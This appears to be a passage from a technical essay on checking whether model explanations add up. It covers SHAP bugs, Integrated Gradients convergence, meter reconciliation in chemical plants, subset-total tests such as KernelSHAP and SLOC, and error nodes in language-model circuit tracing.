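- **A tolerance that was too strict.** The developers corrected this in December 2019 and dealt with tight tolerances again in March 2025. In such cases the attributions may be fine and the alarm false.
- **An integer overflow.** This happens when a number is too large for the memory that holds it, here 32 bits, and turns into a different number. The developers fixed an overflow behind failures of the check in March 2025.
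- **Wrong constants.** In May 2026 they corrected the handling of XGBoost models with several classes on graphics processors. XGBoost is a library for building tree models, and it starts each class's prediction from a constant. The explainer did not preserve these constants, which left the sums off by a fixed amount.

The wrong constants are a good argument against automatic adjustment. The mistake was in the starting point, so the attributions may have been correct. Spreading the offset over the features would have made them wrong and removed the gap that pointed to the bug.

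The March 2025 release also corrected wrong SHAP values for missing data in models from newer versions of scikit-learn, another machine-learning library. If an explainer sends a missing value down a different branch from the one the model uses, it explains a prediction that the model never made. Checking the sum against the model's output detects this whenever the two branches lead to different outputs. The developers do not say whether they found the fault this way.

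Similar problems have occurred with explanations of neural networks. In October 2023, SHAP's DeepExplainer, which approximates attributions for these networks, gained a default check that attributions for PyTorch models sum to the model's output. In April 2024, a user reported on SHAP's issue tracker that explanations of a TensorFlow model did not sum to its output.

The most extreme reported failure is also the least certain, because its source, *SHAP Exception* (2021), is a blog post that looks like a copy of a question from another site. In it, a user describes a tree model with 164 features. TreeExplainer stopped because the SHAP values summed to about 25.7 trillion, while the model's output was 106,205. The error message included suggestions to check the shape of the data, try a different version of SHAP or, if the difference was acceptable, disable the check.

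The post does not establish a cause, so it is weak evidence about any particular bug. Rounding in deep trees is one possibility, since the user's settings did not limit the depth. But the user also had no success with a model trained on only 500 rows, whose trees would have been much shallower. The case does show what an adjustment could hide. The average output was 15,981, so dividing every attribution by about 285 million would have made the list add up. A chart of relative importance would have looked the same, and the user would have had no reason to suspect an error.

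Rounding error is a real problem in deep trees, and the gap is a good way to measure it. Wettenstein and colleagues trained tree models of increasing depth on images of clothing and recorded how far the attributions were from adding up to the model's output. The standard TreeSHAP algorithm became unstable beyond a depth of 32 because it adds and subtracts very large intermediate numbers whose difference should be small, which leaves their rounding errors in the result. Wettenstein and colleagues proposed a replacement that avoids those subtractions by averaging over eight fixed points, and it stayed accurate at every depth they tested. Li, Yu and Low (2026) found in *TreeGrad-Ranker* that another algorithm, Linear TreeShap, can have a numerical error 10¹⁵ times that of a stable alternative, even though it is exact in theory.

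Yet the replacement computes path-dependent SHAP, so it reproduces the two-condition tree's values of 32.5 and 17.5 very precisely. TreeExplainer also has a faster option that considers only one order of the features. For the tree that tests A first, this option assigns 40 to A and 10 to B, and these values also pass the check.

### Convergence checks for Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients has no sampling noise either, but its gap depends on the number of steps. In the credit model, eight steps are enough to meet the 5% tolerance that Sundararajan and colleagues used in 2017. A percentage tolerance works badly when large positive and negative attributions nearly cancel, because the target total is then close to zero. Dividing the gap by the sum of the absolute attributions avoids this problem.

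Captum, a library for explaining PyTorch models, runs *Integrated Gradients* with 50 steps by default. If the user asks, it also returns a *convergence delta*, which is the gap with its sign reversed. The documentation describes the delta as a possible proxy for the correctness of the approximation but sets no threshold. In the source code, Captum computes the delta after the attributions and returns both without correcting anything. This preserves more information than SHAP's tree check, but the user has to ask for the delta and decide whether it is too large.

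A worked example from Captum shows how cancellation affects the delta. For positive inputs with x₁ above 1, the model returns x₁ − 1 − x₂ when that is positive and 0 otherwise. The input is (5, 2) and the baseline is (0, 0), so the target total is 2. With 100 steps, the software returns attributions of 3.3428 and −1.3371, and a delta of 0.0057. The output is flat for the first third of the path and then rises steadily, so the exact attributions can be calculated by hand as 10/3 and −4/3. The errors are about 0.0095 and −0.0038, which partly cancel, so the delta is 40% smaller than the larger error. Both errors are negligible here, but larger errors can cancel in the same way.

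Language models may need far more steps than the 2017 advice suggests. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested nine settings between 100 and 1,500 steps and settled on 500 for the Falcon, Llama and Mistral models because the delta hardly changed beyond that. It used 1,000 for Qwen, which converged more slowly. But the delta can level off far from zero, and the remaining gap then has a cause that more steps will not remove.

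Some researchers check the individual attributions as well as the sum. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) divides a network's output among the paths through its layers and tests the method on 1,012 images of the digit 3. Even at the smallest number of steps, the error in the sum was below 1% of the change in output. The researchers still compared each path's contribution with its value at 512 steps and checked whether the highest-ranked paths stayed the same. At 64 steps, the overlap with the 512-step ranking exceeded 0.9 for the vast majority of images.

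*GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining Earth-system models, takes a similar approach. Its attributions accounted for 99.42% of a change in predicted temperature with four steps and 99.99% with 64. The researchers also measured the correlation between the attributions from m steps and those from 2m steps. This can reveal two attributions that are still changing in opposite directions while their sum stays fixed. Neither test shows that the straight line from baseline to input was the right path. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that every path method is additive, so the sum can't be used to choose between paths.

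Some methods leave a gap even when they are computed without error. Path-weighted Integrated Gradients multiplies the gradients at each point α on the path by a weight g(α) before adding them up. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) calls the resulting gap a *completeness residual* and shows that it is generally not zero. If the weight in the credit model is 2α, which emphasizes points near the applicant, the exact attributions are 50, −20 and 60. They sum to 90, so the exact gap is −10, and using more steps won't remove it. The right test here is whether the computed gap approaches −10. Forcing it to zero would undo part of the weighting the user chose.

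Michiels and colleagues make a related defense of causal Integrated Gradients, which follows a path based on causal relationships between features. On a dataset with 6,941 features, its median delta was 0.0675, about 20 times that of ordinary Integrated Gradients. They attribute the larger delta to the extra estimation their method needs, and do not regard it as a sign of worse attributions.

They are right that the two deltas don't show which method answers the better question. But the larger delta still measures a numerical error in their own method, and they have limited evidence that this error is harmless. They show that doubling the number of steps roughly halves the delta on synthetic data, where they know the exact causal relationships. On real data they have to fit a model of those relationships, and they acknowledge that its errors may vary irregularly along the path. The synthetic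 test therefore doesn't establish how quickly the delta shrinks on real data.

### How chemical plants look for faulty meters

Chemical engineers face a version of this problem with flow measurements. In steady operation, the mass entering a pipe junction must equal the mass leaving it, but meters are imprecise and their readings rarely balance. Engineers adjust the readings until they balance, which they call *data reconciliation*. A *gross error* is a serious fault in a single meter, as opposed to ordinary noise.

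Take one inlet that splits into outlets A and B. If the meters read y₁, y₂ and y₃, the imbalance is b = y₁ − y₂ − y₃. Standard reconciliation looks for the adjusted flows a₁, a₂ and a₃ that minimize

Σ (aᵢ − yᵢ)² / σᵢ², subject to a₁ = a₂ + a₃,

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of meter i's normal error. The solution divides the imbalance in proportion to the variances, just as variance weighting does for attributions.

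Before accepting the result, engineers can run the *global test*, which for one balance is

γ = b² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃²).

This is the square of the z above. If the meters' only errors are independent and normally distributed, γ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 3.84 5% of the time. For a plant with several junctions, b becomes a vector of imbalances with covariance matrix V, and the statistic is bᵀV⁻¹b.

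Suppose every meter's error has a standard deviation of 2 tonnes per hour. The meters on the inlet and outlet A happen to read correctly, but the meter on outlet B reads 9 tonnes per hour too high.

| Stream | True flow | Meter reading | Reconciled flow | Flow without B's meter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inlet | 100 | 100 | 103 | 100 |
| Outlet A | 60 | 60 | 57 | 60 |
| Outlet B | 40 | 49 | 46 | 40 |

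The imbalance is −9 and its variance is 12, so γ is 6.75 and the test raises an alarm. If the engineers ignore it and reconcile anyway, they adjust each meter's reading by 3 tonnes. The reconciled flows balance, but all three are now wrong. The total squared error still falls, from 81 to 54, so the arithmetic argument for equal shares holds. But anyone who relies on the inlet flow is worse off, because that reading was right before the adjustment.

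Differences in the meters' precision can make this worse. If the inlet meter has a standard deviation of 4 and the others have 1, γ is 4.5, which is still above the threshold. Reconciliation then gives flows of 108, 59.5 and 48.5. It adjusts the sound inlet meter's reading by 8 of the 9 tonnes, because that meter is normally the least precise, and barely changes the faulty meter's reading.

It is safer to test the raw readings, then find and repair the faulty meter, before reconciling. If the engineers know that B's meter is at fault, they can discard its reading and calculate the flow as 100 − 60, which is exactly right. This calculation uses the only balance, however, so they have nothing left to check the result against. The engineers also cannot identify the faulty meter from a single balance. Dividing each adjustment by its own standard deviation gives 2.6 for all three streams, so none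 stands out. They need to inspect the meters or use another balance that includes only some of them.

The test can also miss a real fault that is small compared with normal noise. With the original meters, an error of 3 tonnes in one of them would trigger the alarm only about 14% of the time. Some larger faults never affect the balance at all:

- If the inlet meter and outlet A's meter both read 9 tonnes too high, the readings are 109, 69 and 40, which balance.
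- If every meter reads 5% too high because of a shared calibration mistake, the readings are 105, 63 and 42.
- If someone swaps the labels on the two outlets, the readings are 100, 40 and 60. This is the same kind of error as giving A's contribution to C.

An imbalance can also occur when every meter is right. If 9 tonnes per hour leak from outlet B before its meter, the readings are 100, 60 and 31. The global test again gives 6.75, but here the error is the assumption that all the mass leaves through the metered outlets. Reconciliation would change the flows to 97, 63 and 34, replacing three correct readings with wrong ones and hiding the leak. Likewise, when attributions measure local effects, a gap may show only that someone has compared them with a total they were not designed to add up to.

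## Requiring many totals instead of one

Engineers can often find a faulty meter by checking a second balance, and additional totals can help find faulty attributions in the same way. Anyone who can run the model can get another total by setting some of the features to the baseline and running it again. If only the features in a subset S keep the applicant's values, their attributions should sum to v(S) − v(∅), the output for that subset minus the baseline output.

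### What each extra total rules out

In the previous section, a method returned 0, 1, 3 and −1 for features A to D instead of 3, 1, 0 and −1. The mistake left no gap because both lists add up to 3. Running the model with only A and B present reveals it. If the features don't interact, the output changes by 4, but the returned values for A and B add up to 1. Running the model with only A and C doesn't reveal the mistake, because the errors in their two values cancel and the total is 3 either way.

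Each total is one linear equation, and an error goes undetected if it sums to zero within every subset tested. With d features and r independent totals, the undetected errors form a space of d − r dimensions. For example, with four features, testing the full set, {A, B} and {A, C} leaves one dimension, in which A and D can be too high and B and C too low by the same amount. The list 5, −1, −2, 1 therefore passes all three tests. Testing {C, D} would add nothing, since without interactions its total is the full total minus that of {A, B}. Testing {A, D} would detect every remaining error.

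The same count limits what an adjustment can achieve. If the raw errors are independent and equally variable, moving the list to the nearest one that meets r totals removes r/d of the expected squared error. Equal shares are the case r = 1. For a photo of 50,176 pixels, a thousand totals would remove 2% and leave 49,176 dimensions of error. Researchers can instead reduce d by giving one number to each of 196 regions. Then 196 independent totals determine every number, provided the regions don't interact.

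### Totals that contradict each other

When features do interact, there may be no list of attributions that fits all the totals. Take f = x₁x₂ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). Changing either feature alone to 1 leaves the output at 0, so each attribution should be 0. Changing both raises it to 1, so the attributions should sum to 1. No pair of numbers meets all three requirements. The Shapley values, ½ and ½, match the full total and miss each single-feature total by ½.

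The mismatch can be much larger with more features. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a model multiplies inputs of 1, 2 and 10, and each feature has a Shapley value of 6.67. Every single feature and every pair has a total of zero, but adding their Shapley values gives 6.67 for each single feature and 13.33 for each pair.

Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, use this mismatch as a diagnostic. A single list can match every subset total only if each feature adds the same amount to every subset it joins. Their *Shapley residual* measures how far a feature departs from that, and it is zero if the feature doesn't interact with the others. They compare x₁ + x₂ + x₃ with x₁ + 2x₂x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), with independent inputs that average zero. Both models output 3, and all the Shapley values are 1. These values match every subset total in the first model,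 but in the second they fail only for the four subsets that contain exactly one of x₂ and x₃. The residuals of x₂ and x₃ are therefore nonzero in the second model, while the residual of x₁ is zero.

In their other example, a university scores applicants by g + d − 2dg and admits those who score above zero. The value of g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and d is 1 or −1 depending on the department. A woman who applies to department 1 scores 0, so the university rejects her. A man applying to the same department would score 2. Yet if both features average zero and are independent, her Shapley values for gender and department are both 0. These values add up to her score, and an auditor who saw only them might conclude that gender played no part. The subset totals contradict that conclusion, because the expected score is 1 given only her gender and also 1 given only her department.

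Correlated features can also cause a misfit, even in a linear model, because some versions of SHAP predict missing features from the known ones. For x₁ + 3x₂ at (1, 1), with a correlation of α between the features, the Shapley values are 1 + α and 3 − α. Each differs from its single-feature total by 2α.

This dependence on how the software fills in missing features is a general weakness of subset totals. A subset total requires a decision about what it means for a feature to be absent, while the full total for a single baseline does not. Sarpong and Commey say this decision is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution. Software can replace missing features with reference values or predict them from the known features, but the two methods give the same totals only when the features are independent. So two people can check the same explanation against different subset totals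 without either making a mistake.

### KernelSHAP as a compromise between the totals

KernelSHAP handles contradictory totals by giving one of them priority. Over all subsets except the empty and the full one, it minimizes

Σ_S w(|S|) × [ v(S) − v(∅) − Σ_{i∈S} φᵢ ]², with w(s) = 1 / [ C(d, s) × s × (d − s) ],

where C(d, s) is the number of subsets of size s. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, present the empty and full sets as side conditions that the solution has to meet exactly. It only has to come as close as possible to the other subsets. With ten features, a subset of one has 70 times the weight of a subset of five. If the software uses every subset, the solution is the exact Shapley value.

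The full total can't reveal any error in KernelSHAP's output, but the other subsets still can. Musco and Witter (2025), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, split the misfit into two parts in the course of a proof. For any list that meets the full total,

weighted misfit = misfit of the exact Shapley values + (total squared error) / d.

The first part comes from interactions (or correlated data), and the second from mistakes. In the credit model, all six partial subsets have a weight of 1/6, so the weighted misfit is a plain average:

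| Attributions for income, debt and history | Average squared misfit over six subsets | Total squared error against the Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| 45, −20, 55 (Shapley value) | 150 | 0 |
| 40, −10, 50 (raised one at a time, then adjusted) | 200 | 150 |
| 26.7, 26.7, 26.7 (flat) | 1,256 | 3,317 |

All three lists have a gap of zero, but ranking them by misfit gives the correct order. This doesn't require knowing the true values, because the interaction part of the misfit is the same for every list and cancels in a comparison. The misfit doesn't show how good the best list is, because an auditor who sees only a misfit of 150 can't tell whether it comes from interactions or mistakes.

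The rule also requires every list to have the correct sum. The unadjusted list of 30, −20 and 40 also has an average misfit of 150, because it is wrong for only one of the six subsets, but its squared error is 450.

In practice KernelSHAP samples subsets, and the misfits help to estimate its accuracy. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that its errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, and they derive a formula for the standard deviations of these errors that uses the squared misfits. In a test with four features, the formula agreed well with the spread of repeated runs, even at the smallest sample size tested, 256. If the features don't interact, there is no misfit, and the estimates are exact once the sample contains enough independent totals.

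Better sampling can eliminate some errors. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that if the software pairs each sampled subset with its complement, KernelSHAP's estimates are exact for models whose interactions involve at most two features, again given enough independent totals. If the software samples whole orders of the features instead, one order and its reverse are enough. In the credit model, the order income, debt, history gives contributions of 30, −20 and 70, and the reverse order gives 60, −20 and 40. Their averages, 45, −20 and 55, are the exact Shapley values. Even these values miss four of the six subset totals by 15 points each, so a large misfit doesn't prove that the software made an error.

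Musco and Witter improve the choice of subsets. KernelSHAP draws very small and very large subsets most often. Their method, Leverage SHAP, first draws a size, with all sizes equally likely, and then a random subset of that size. They tested it on tree models for eight datasets with 4 to 101 features, where a special algorithm supplies the exact values. With ten model runs per feature, the average squared errors, as a share of the squared size of the true list, were:

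| Method | Census income, 12 features | Communities, 101 features |
|---|---|---|
| Basic KernelSHAP | 0.0673 | 0.120 |
| Optimized KernelSHAP in the SHAP library | 0.0099 | 0.0233 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.0048 | 0.0156 |

Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the optimized KernelSHAP across all datasets and sample sizes, excluding cases where both methods were exact. On the census data, basic KernelSHAP had 14 times the error of Leverage SHAP, although both methods always produce lists with a gap of zero.

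The guarantee for Leverage SHAP weakens as the exact Shapley values fit the partial subsets less well. When Musco and Witter artificially increased this misfit, all the samplers they tested became less accurate. Their figures for four small datasets imply that, in a typical trained model, the exact Shapley values leave 21% to 28% of the misfit that a flat list would have. No list that matches the full total can leave less, however many samples the software draws.

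### Matching many regions of an image

In *Soft Local Completeness*, Haddad, Barkan and colleagues (2025) present SLOC, an image explanation method that requires approximate totals over many parts of the image. They object to scaling a finished map until it adds up, because this "external adjustment" has no connection to how the method found the attributions. They also note that several methods without additivity do well in fidelity tests, and they conclude that a single total is too weak a requirement.

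Their example is a photo with a great grey owl near the center. The model's response to an image is the probability it gives the owl class for that image minus the probability it gives the same class for a black image. The response is 0.8 for the photo and for three copies with different areas blacked out, so the attributions of the visible pixels should sum to 0.8 in all four images. Only a central stripe is visible in all four, so spreading 0.8 over the stripe and giving the other pixels zero meets all four requirements.

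This relies on strong assumptions. If no attribution is negative, every pixel in each hidden area must have an attribution of zero, since hiding those pixels left the sum unchanged. If negative values are possible, positive and negative errors can cancel inside a hidden area. The four totals also don't determine the pattern within the stripe. Haddad and colleagues spread the 0.8 evenly there only because they had no further information.

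Real images rarely allow a perfect fit, so SLOC minimizes the misfit over many random masks:

L = (1 / 2M) × Σₘ (1/|m|) × [ r(m) − Σ aᵢ ]².

Here M is the number of masks, |m| is the number of pixels that mask m leaves visible, r(m) is the model's response to the masked image, and the inner sum runs over the visible pixels. Because of the division by |m|, a single training step with only one mask and a learning rate of 1 closes the gap by dividing it equally among the visible pixels. SLOC therefore applies the equal-shares adjustment from earlier sections to many overlapping regions at once. A pixel keeps a high value only if matching the model's responses for the regions that contain it continues to require one.

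The full loss has two more terms, which favor maps that are smooth and have few large values. When the masks leave several maps equally good, as the counting argument shows they can, these terms determine which one is chosen. Part of a map's tidy appearance may therefore come from these terms rather than from the model.

SLOC doesn't guarantee that the final map adds up to the full response. For example, a photo might have an owl in each half, either of which is enough for a response of 0.8. If the masks show the left half, the right half and the whole photo, the best fit without the extra penalties gives each owl 0.6. These sum to 1.2, which is 50% more than the actual response. Forcing the map to add up would lower each owl to 0.4, which would match the response to the whole photo but underestimate the response to either owl alone.

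Haddad and colleagues compared SLOC with 14 other methods. One of their main scores is the result of an insertion test minus the result of a deletion test. The insertion test starts with a blank image, adds the most important pixels first and measures how quickly the model's confidence rises. The deletion test does the opposite, removing the most important pixels first. The table gives this score and two others, and higher is better for all three.

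| Test and network | SLOC | Best other method | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion minus deletion, DenseNet | 51.4 | 46.7 | 32.9 |
| Insertion minus deletion, ViT-Small | 54.0 | 42.0 | not tested |
| FunnyBirds, ResNet-50 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| FunnyBirds, ViT-Base | 0.88 | 0.87 | not tested |
| Overlap with human outlines, ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.48 |

The first two rows use 10,000 ImageNet photos. Integrated Gradients meets the full total when computed exactly, but it does much worse than SLOC, which meets many totals approximately. SLOC did not come first on every measure of this kind. On DenseNet, it came second on one of the eight measures and fifth on another.

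SLOC also has a built-in advantage on these tests, which measure how the model responds to removing or restoring parts of the image. Its loss favors maps that predict how the model responds when parts of the image turn black. The tests use only the order in which a map ranks the pixels, while the loss uses the map's values. But a method that trains on masked images should do well on tests that use them, even if masked images reveal little about how the model treats ordinary photos. One variant, SLOCm, tracks the insertion-minus-deletion score on each image during training and keeps the map that scores best, so its higher score of 56.4 on DenseNet is partly a result of selecting maps by the test itself.

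FunnyBirds is a more independent check. It removes whole parts of a bird, and some of its training images also have parts missing, so the altered images resemble ones the model was trained on. SLOC still came first, but its lead on the second network was only 0.01.

The last row shows how well the maps match outlines that people drew around the objects in 4,276 photos. Deep Integrated Explanations, which integrates gradients over a network's internal layers, scored highest by a clear margin, at 0.66. SLOC didn't come first on the other two segmentation measures either. Haddad and colleagues reply that a model may recognize an object from a small part of it, so a faithful map need not cover the whole object. This is a good reason not to treat the result as evidence of low fidelity, but it also means that the only test without altered images can't confirm SLOC's fidelity.

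### Several totals in official statistics

Statistical offices often have totals at more than one level. The US Census Bureau adjusts its state estimates to a national figure, then adjusts its county estimates to the new state figures. Ghosh and Steorts (2013), in *Two-stage Benchmarking as Applied to Small Area Estimation*, combine the two steps. They choose the adjusted values for counties (θ̂ᵢⱼ) and states (δᵢ) that minimize the expected value of

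Σᵢ Σⱼ ξᵢⱼ (θ̂ᵢⱼ − θᵢⱼ)² + Σᵢ φᵢ (δᵢ − θ̄ᵢ)²,

where θᵢⱼ and θ̄ᵢ are the true values for county j and for state i. The weights ξᵢⱼ and φᵢ set the cost of errors at each level. The counties must agree with their state, and the states with the national figure.

Only the national figure comes from outside. The state figures are also unknowns, and the proof reduces all the requirements to a single equation for the counties. The resulting tables are consistent, but they protect against wrong county figures no better than a single total does. Likewise, an image map in which pixels sum to regions and regions sum to the full response rules out more errors than a single total only if someone runs the model on the regions separately.

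Ghosh and Steorts also point out that no sensible way of meeting the total can be best for every area. All the methods have to make the same overall change, so one that moves some areas less must move others more. They compared four methods on estimates of how many people lacked health insurance in 96 groups of Asian Americans, and none was best for every group.

Outside totals for separate regions do add information. The simulation by Bhowmick and colleagues described earlier also had a version with five regional totals instead of one overall total. The regions were equal in size and didn't overlap, and the totals were exactly right. The table gives the median squared error of the area figures over 500 simulated surveys.

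| Fitted model | Areas | No benchmarking | One total | Five totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 6.99 | 1.58 | 0.56 |
| Correct | 40 | 7.73 | 4.84 | 0.68 |
| Correct | 100 | 3.25 | 2.77 | 1.53 |
| Two variables missing | 20 | 7.63 | 1.33 | 0.56 |
| Two variables missing | 40 | 8.10 | 4.17 | 0.75 |
| Two variables missing | 100 | 3.14 | 2.71 | 1.51 |

Requiring five totals gave a lower error than requiring one in every row of the table. With 100 areas and a correct model, five totals cut the error by 53%, although they constrained only 5 of 100 dimensions. As with one total, most of the gain came from a few large areas. On the log scale, five totals cut the error by only 2%, from 0.567 to 0.555.

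On that scale, the kind of mistake in the model matters more. With two variables missing and 100 areas, requiring one total lowered the error from 0.671 to 0.578, and requiring five lowered it only a little further, to 0.553.

With five totals, the errors are also nearly the same whether or not the model is missing variables. That is good for the published figures, but it makes the faulty model harder to notice. The fault is easier to detect in the unconstrained fit, because its uncertainty intervals widen when the variables are missing.

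Bhowmick and colleagues estimate child poverty in Maryland from synthetic survey data for 24 counties and two age groups, which makes 48 unknown figures. They impose a total for each county and one state total for the younger group, leaving 23 dimensions free. The errors that remain must be equal and opposite for the two age groups within a county, so if one figure is 50 too high, the other is 50 too low. The two figures therefore have the same standard error.

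The true poverty counts match all of these totals, however many the statisticians add. But if a model's features interact, forcing a list of attributions to match the total for a second subset exactly can move it further from the Shapley values. In the credit model, requiring income alone to match its total of 30, while keeping the full sum at 80, would change income's attribution from the correct 45 to 30, an error of 15.

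### Keeping some totals back for testing

Like the full total, a subset total can't test an explanation that has been adjusted to match it. If an analyst fits income, debt and history to their single-feature totals, the list is 30, −20 and 40, which matches those three totals by construction. The total for income and history together, which the analyst didn't use, is 100, but their values in the list add up to only 70. The difference of 30 is due to an interaction that the list leaves out.

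The remedy is to fit the explanation to some subsets and test it on others. The researchers behind *SPEX* (2025), a method for finding interactions in language models, tested each explanation on 10,000 random masks. They measured how well it predicted the model's output with

R² = 1 − Σ (predicted − actual)² / Σ (actual − average)².

A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. Over all eight subsets in the credit model, the Shapley values score 0.92, the list adjusted by equal shares scores 0.89, and the flat list scores 0.34. The score rises to 1 if the explanation includes a fifth number, an interaction of 30 points between income and history, alongside the baseline and the three features' own effects. Including interactions also helps separate them from mistakes. If it improves the score on unused subsets, at least part of the misfit came from forcing interactions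 into single-feature numbers.

Held-out totals can also help someone choose an adjustment. The raw list of 30, −20 and 40 needs another 30 points. The average squared misfit on the six partial subsets is 150 if those points go to income and history, 200 if they are shared equally, and 228 if the list is scaled proportionally. The three adjustments rank in the same order by distance from the Shapley values. But a single held-out total could mislead. On the subset of income and debt, proportional scaling is wrong by only 6 points, while the exact Shapley values are wrong by 15.

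Even an explanation that matches the model's output on every subset of features is only tested on switching features between the applicant's values and the baseline. The two lenders in an earlier section have models that both give 45 points for the applicant's income. For both, an attribution of +45 predicts the effect of that switch exactly, whichever other features are present. No number of subset totals would reveal that a small increase in income raises the score with one lender and lowers it with the other.

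## Error terms that make a replacement model match a language model exactly

With the methods in the previous section, finding the misfit requires running the model again. *Circuit tracing*, a method for studying language models that Anthropic researchers published in March 2025, includes the misfit as a separate part of the explanation. It replaces parts of a language model with a more interpretable approximation, then adds back the approximation's errors so that the result exactly matches the original output for one prompt.

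### How the replacement works

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score called a logit for every token that could come next. It keeps a list of numbers for each token in the prompt, and each layer adds to these numbers. The two main parts of a layer are attention, which copies information from one token's list to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which then transforms each list separately using thousands of neurons.

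Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes an MLP hard to interpret. A *transcoder* is a second network that researchers train to produce the same output as an MLP from the same input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) used transcoders to trace computations through MLPs in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Researchers call a transcoder's units *features*, though they are not inputs like income or debt. A transcoder usually has far more features than the MLP has neurons, but training penalizes active features, so only a few are active on any token. Many features respond to one recognizable concept, such as sports.

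In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use a *cross-layer* transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The approximate output at layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_{k→ℓ} a_k,

where a_k lists the activations of the features at layer k, and W_{k→ℓ} holds the weights with which they contribute to layer ℓ. The largest version for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with 88 active on an average token, and a normalized reconstruction error of 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, 30 million features left an error of 21.7%.

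When this approximation replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's about 50% of the time. The test was fairly hard because it included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Errors also compound, since each layer's input already contains errors from earlier layers.

To explain a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local replacement model*. They first run the original model on the prompt. They record its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each other token, and the denominators that its normalization steps divide by. They then hold these values fixed, as Ali and colleagues did to repair relevance propagation. Finally, they calculate the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's version,

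e_ℓ = y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ,

and add it back as a constant at every layer and token.

The local replacement model matches all the original logits exactly, but only because each error term e_ℓ is defined as the MLP output y_ℓ minus the transcoder's reconstruction ŷ_ℓ. A transcoder that always returned zero would match just as well, because the error term would contain the whole MLP output. Ameisen and colleagues state that the match doesn't guarantee that the two models use the same mechanisms. They compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges from it further away.

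In the first section, the replacement for the credit model's interaction term returned 18 points where the original returned 30. If the replacement computes 18ih, adding an error term of 12 gives 18ih + 12, which matches the original exactly for that applicant. But if the applicant's income fell to the average, i would be 0, and the original term would return 0 while the corrected replacement would still return 12.

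### Measuring how much influence comes from errors

Ameisen and colleagues draw the local replacement model as an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely outputs. Each edge gives one node's direct contribution to another. With attention and normalization fixed, these contributions are linear, so the edges into each feature sum exactly to its input, and the same is true at the output. Error nodes have edges going out but none coming in, so a reader can see what an error affects but not what caused it.

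*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the full formulas for two scores that measure how much of the graph depends on errors. In an invented graph with one prompt token, one feature, two error nodes and one output, the calculation starts by dividing the absolute value of each edge by the total going into the same node.

| Edge | Contribution | Share of the receiving node's input |
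|---|---|---|
| Token to output | 2 | 0.20 |
| Feature to output | 6 | 0.60 |
| Late error to output | 2 | 0.20 |
| Token to feature | 3 | 0.75 |
| Early error to feature | 1 | 0.25 |

The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt without passing through an error node. The direct edge supplies 0.20 and the path through the feature supplies 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45, so the score is 0.65. The remaining 0.35 comes from the error nodes.

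The *completeness score* looks at one step at a time. Non-error nodes supply 0.80 of the output's input and 0.75 of the feature's. The score averages these shares, weighting each node by its influence on the output, which is 1 for the output itself and 0.60 for the feature:

(1 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.60) = 0.78.

For larger graphs, software puts the shares in a matrix Â and adds up the paths of every length with

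B = Â + Â² + Â³ + … = (I − Â)⁻¹ − I.

Because the scores use absolute values, errors of opposite sign can't cancel each other as they can in a gap.

Ameisen and colleagues report both scores for a prompt that ends "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". With a cross-layer transcoder, completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was almost the same at 0.78, but replacement was only 0.37, probably because paths are longer with per-layer transcoders. On another prompt, the average path had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one. If errors supply 20% of the input at each step, about 60% of the influence (0.80^2.3) avoids them over 2.3 steps. If they supply 22%, about 40% avoids them over 3.7 steps. These rough figures are close to the two replacement scores.

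### A prompt whose graph is mostly errors

One prompt, written in scrambled letters and irregular capitals, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues found features related to refusal further along but couldn't trace them back to anything in the request.

This graph fails as an explanation, but the failure is obvious. If the software had instead spread each error over the active features, the graph would have shown an unbroken path from the request to the refusal. Readers would have had no reason to doubt that path, even though most of the influence along it came from the adjustment.

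Even when an error is recorded separately, treating it as a constant can still be wrong. In the credit example, the error was 12ih, so it depended on the same inputs as the rest of the interaction.

Several findings suggest that transcoder errors also have structure. Zhuo and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. With 10 active features in every layer, the transcoder left 5–12% of the variance unexplained in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last. Doubling the number of features lowered the average unexplained share by about 11% on text that was not used in training. Some of the error must therefore consist of patterns that a larger transcoder can learn, since it couldn't learn to predict pure noise. But if the trend continued, halving the error would take about 76 times as many features.

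Ameisen and colleagues also attribute part of the error to concepts for which the transcoder has no feature. They expect the transcoder to do badly on prompts unlike its training text, such as the scrambled request. We can't tell from this what a particular error represents, but it is a reason not to describe the errors in general as random noise.

### Missing steps that leave no error

The error nodes record only how badly the transcoder reproduces the MLPs, not what the graph omits by fixing the attention patterns.

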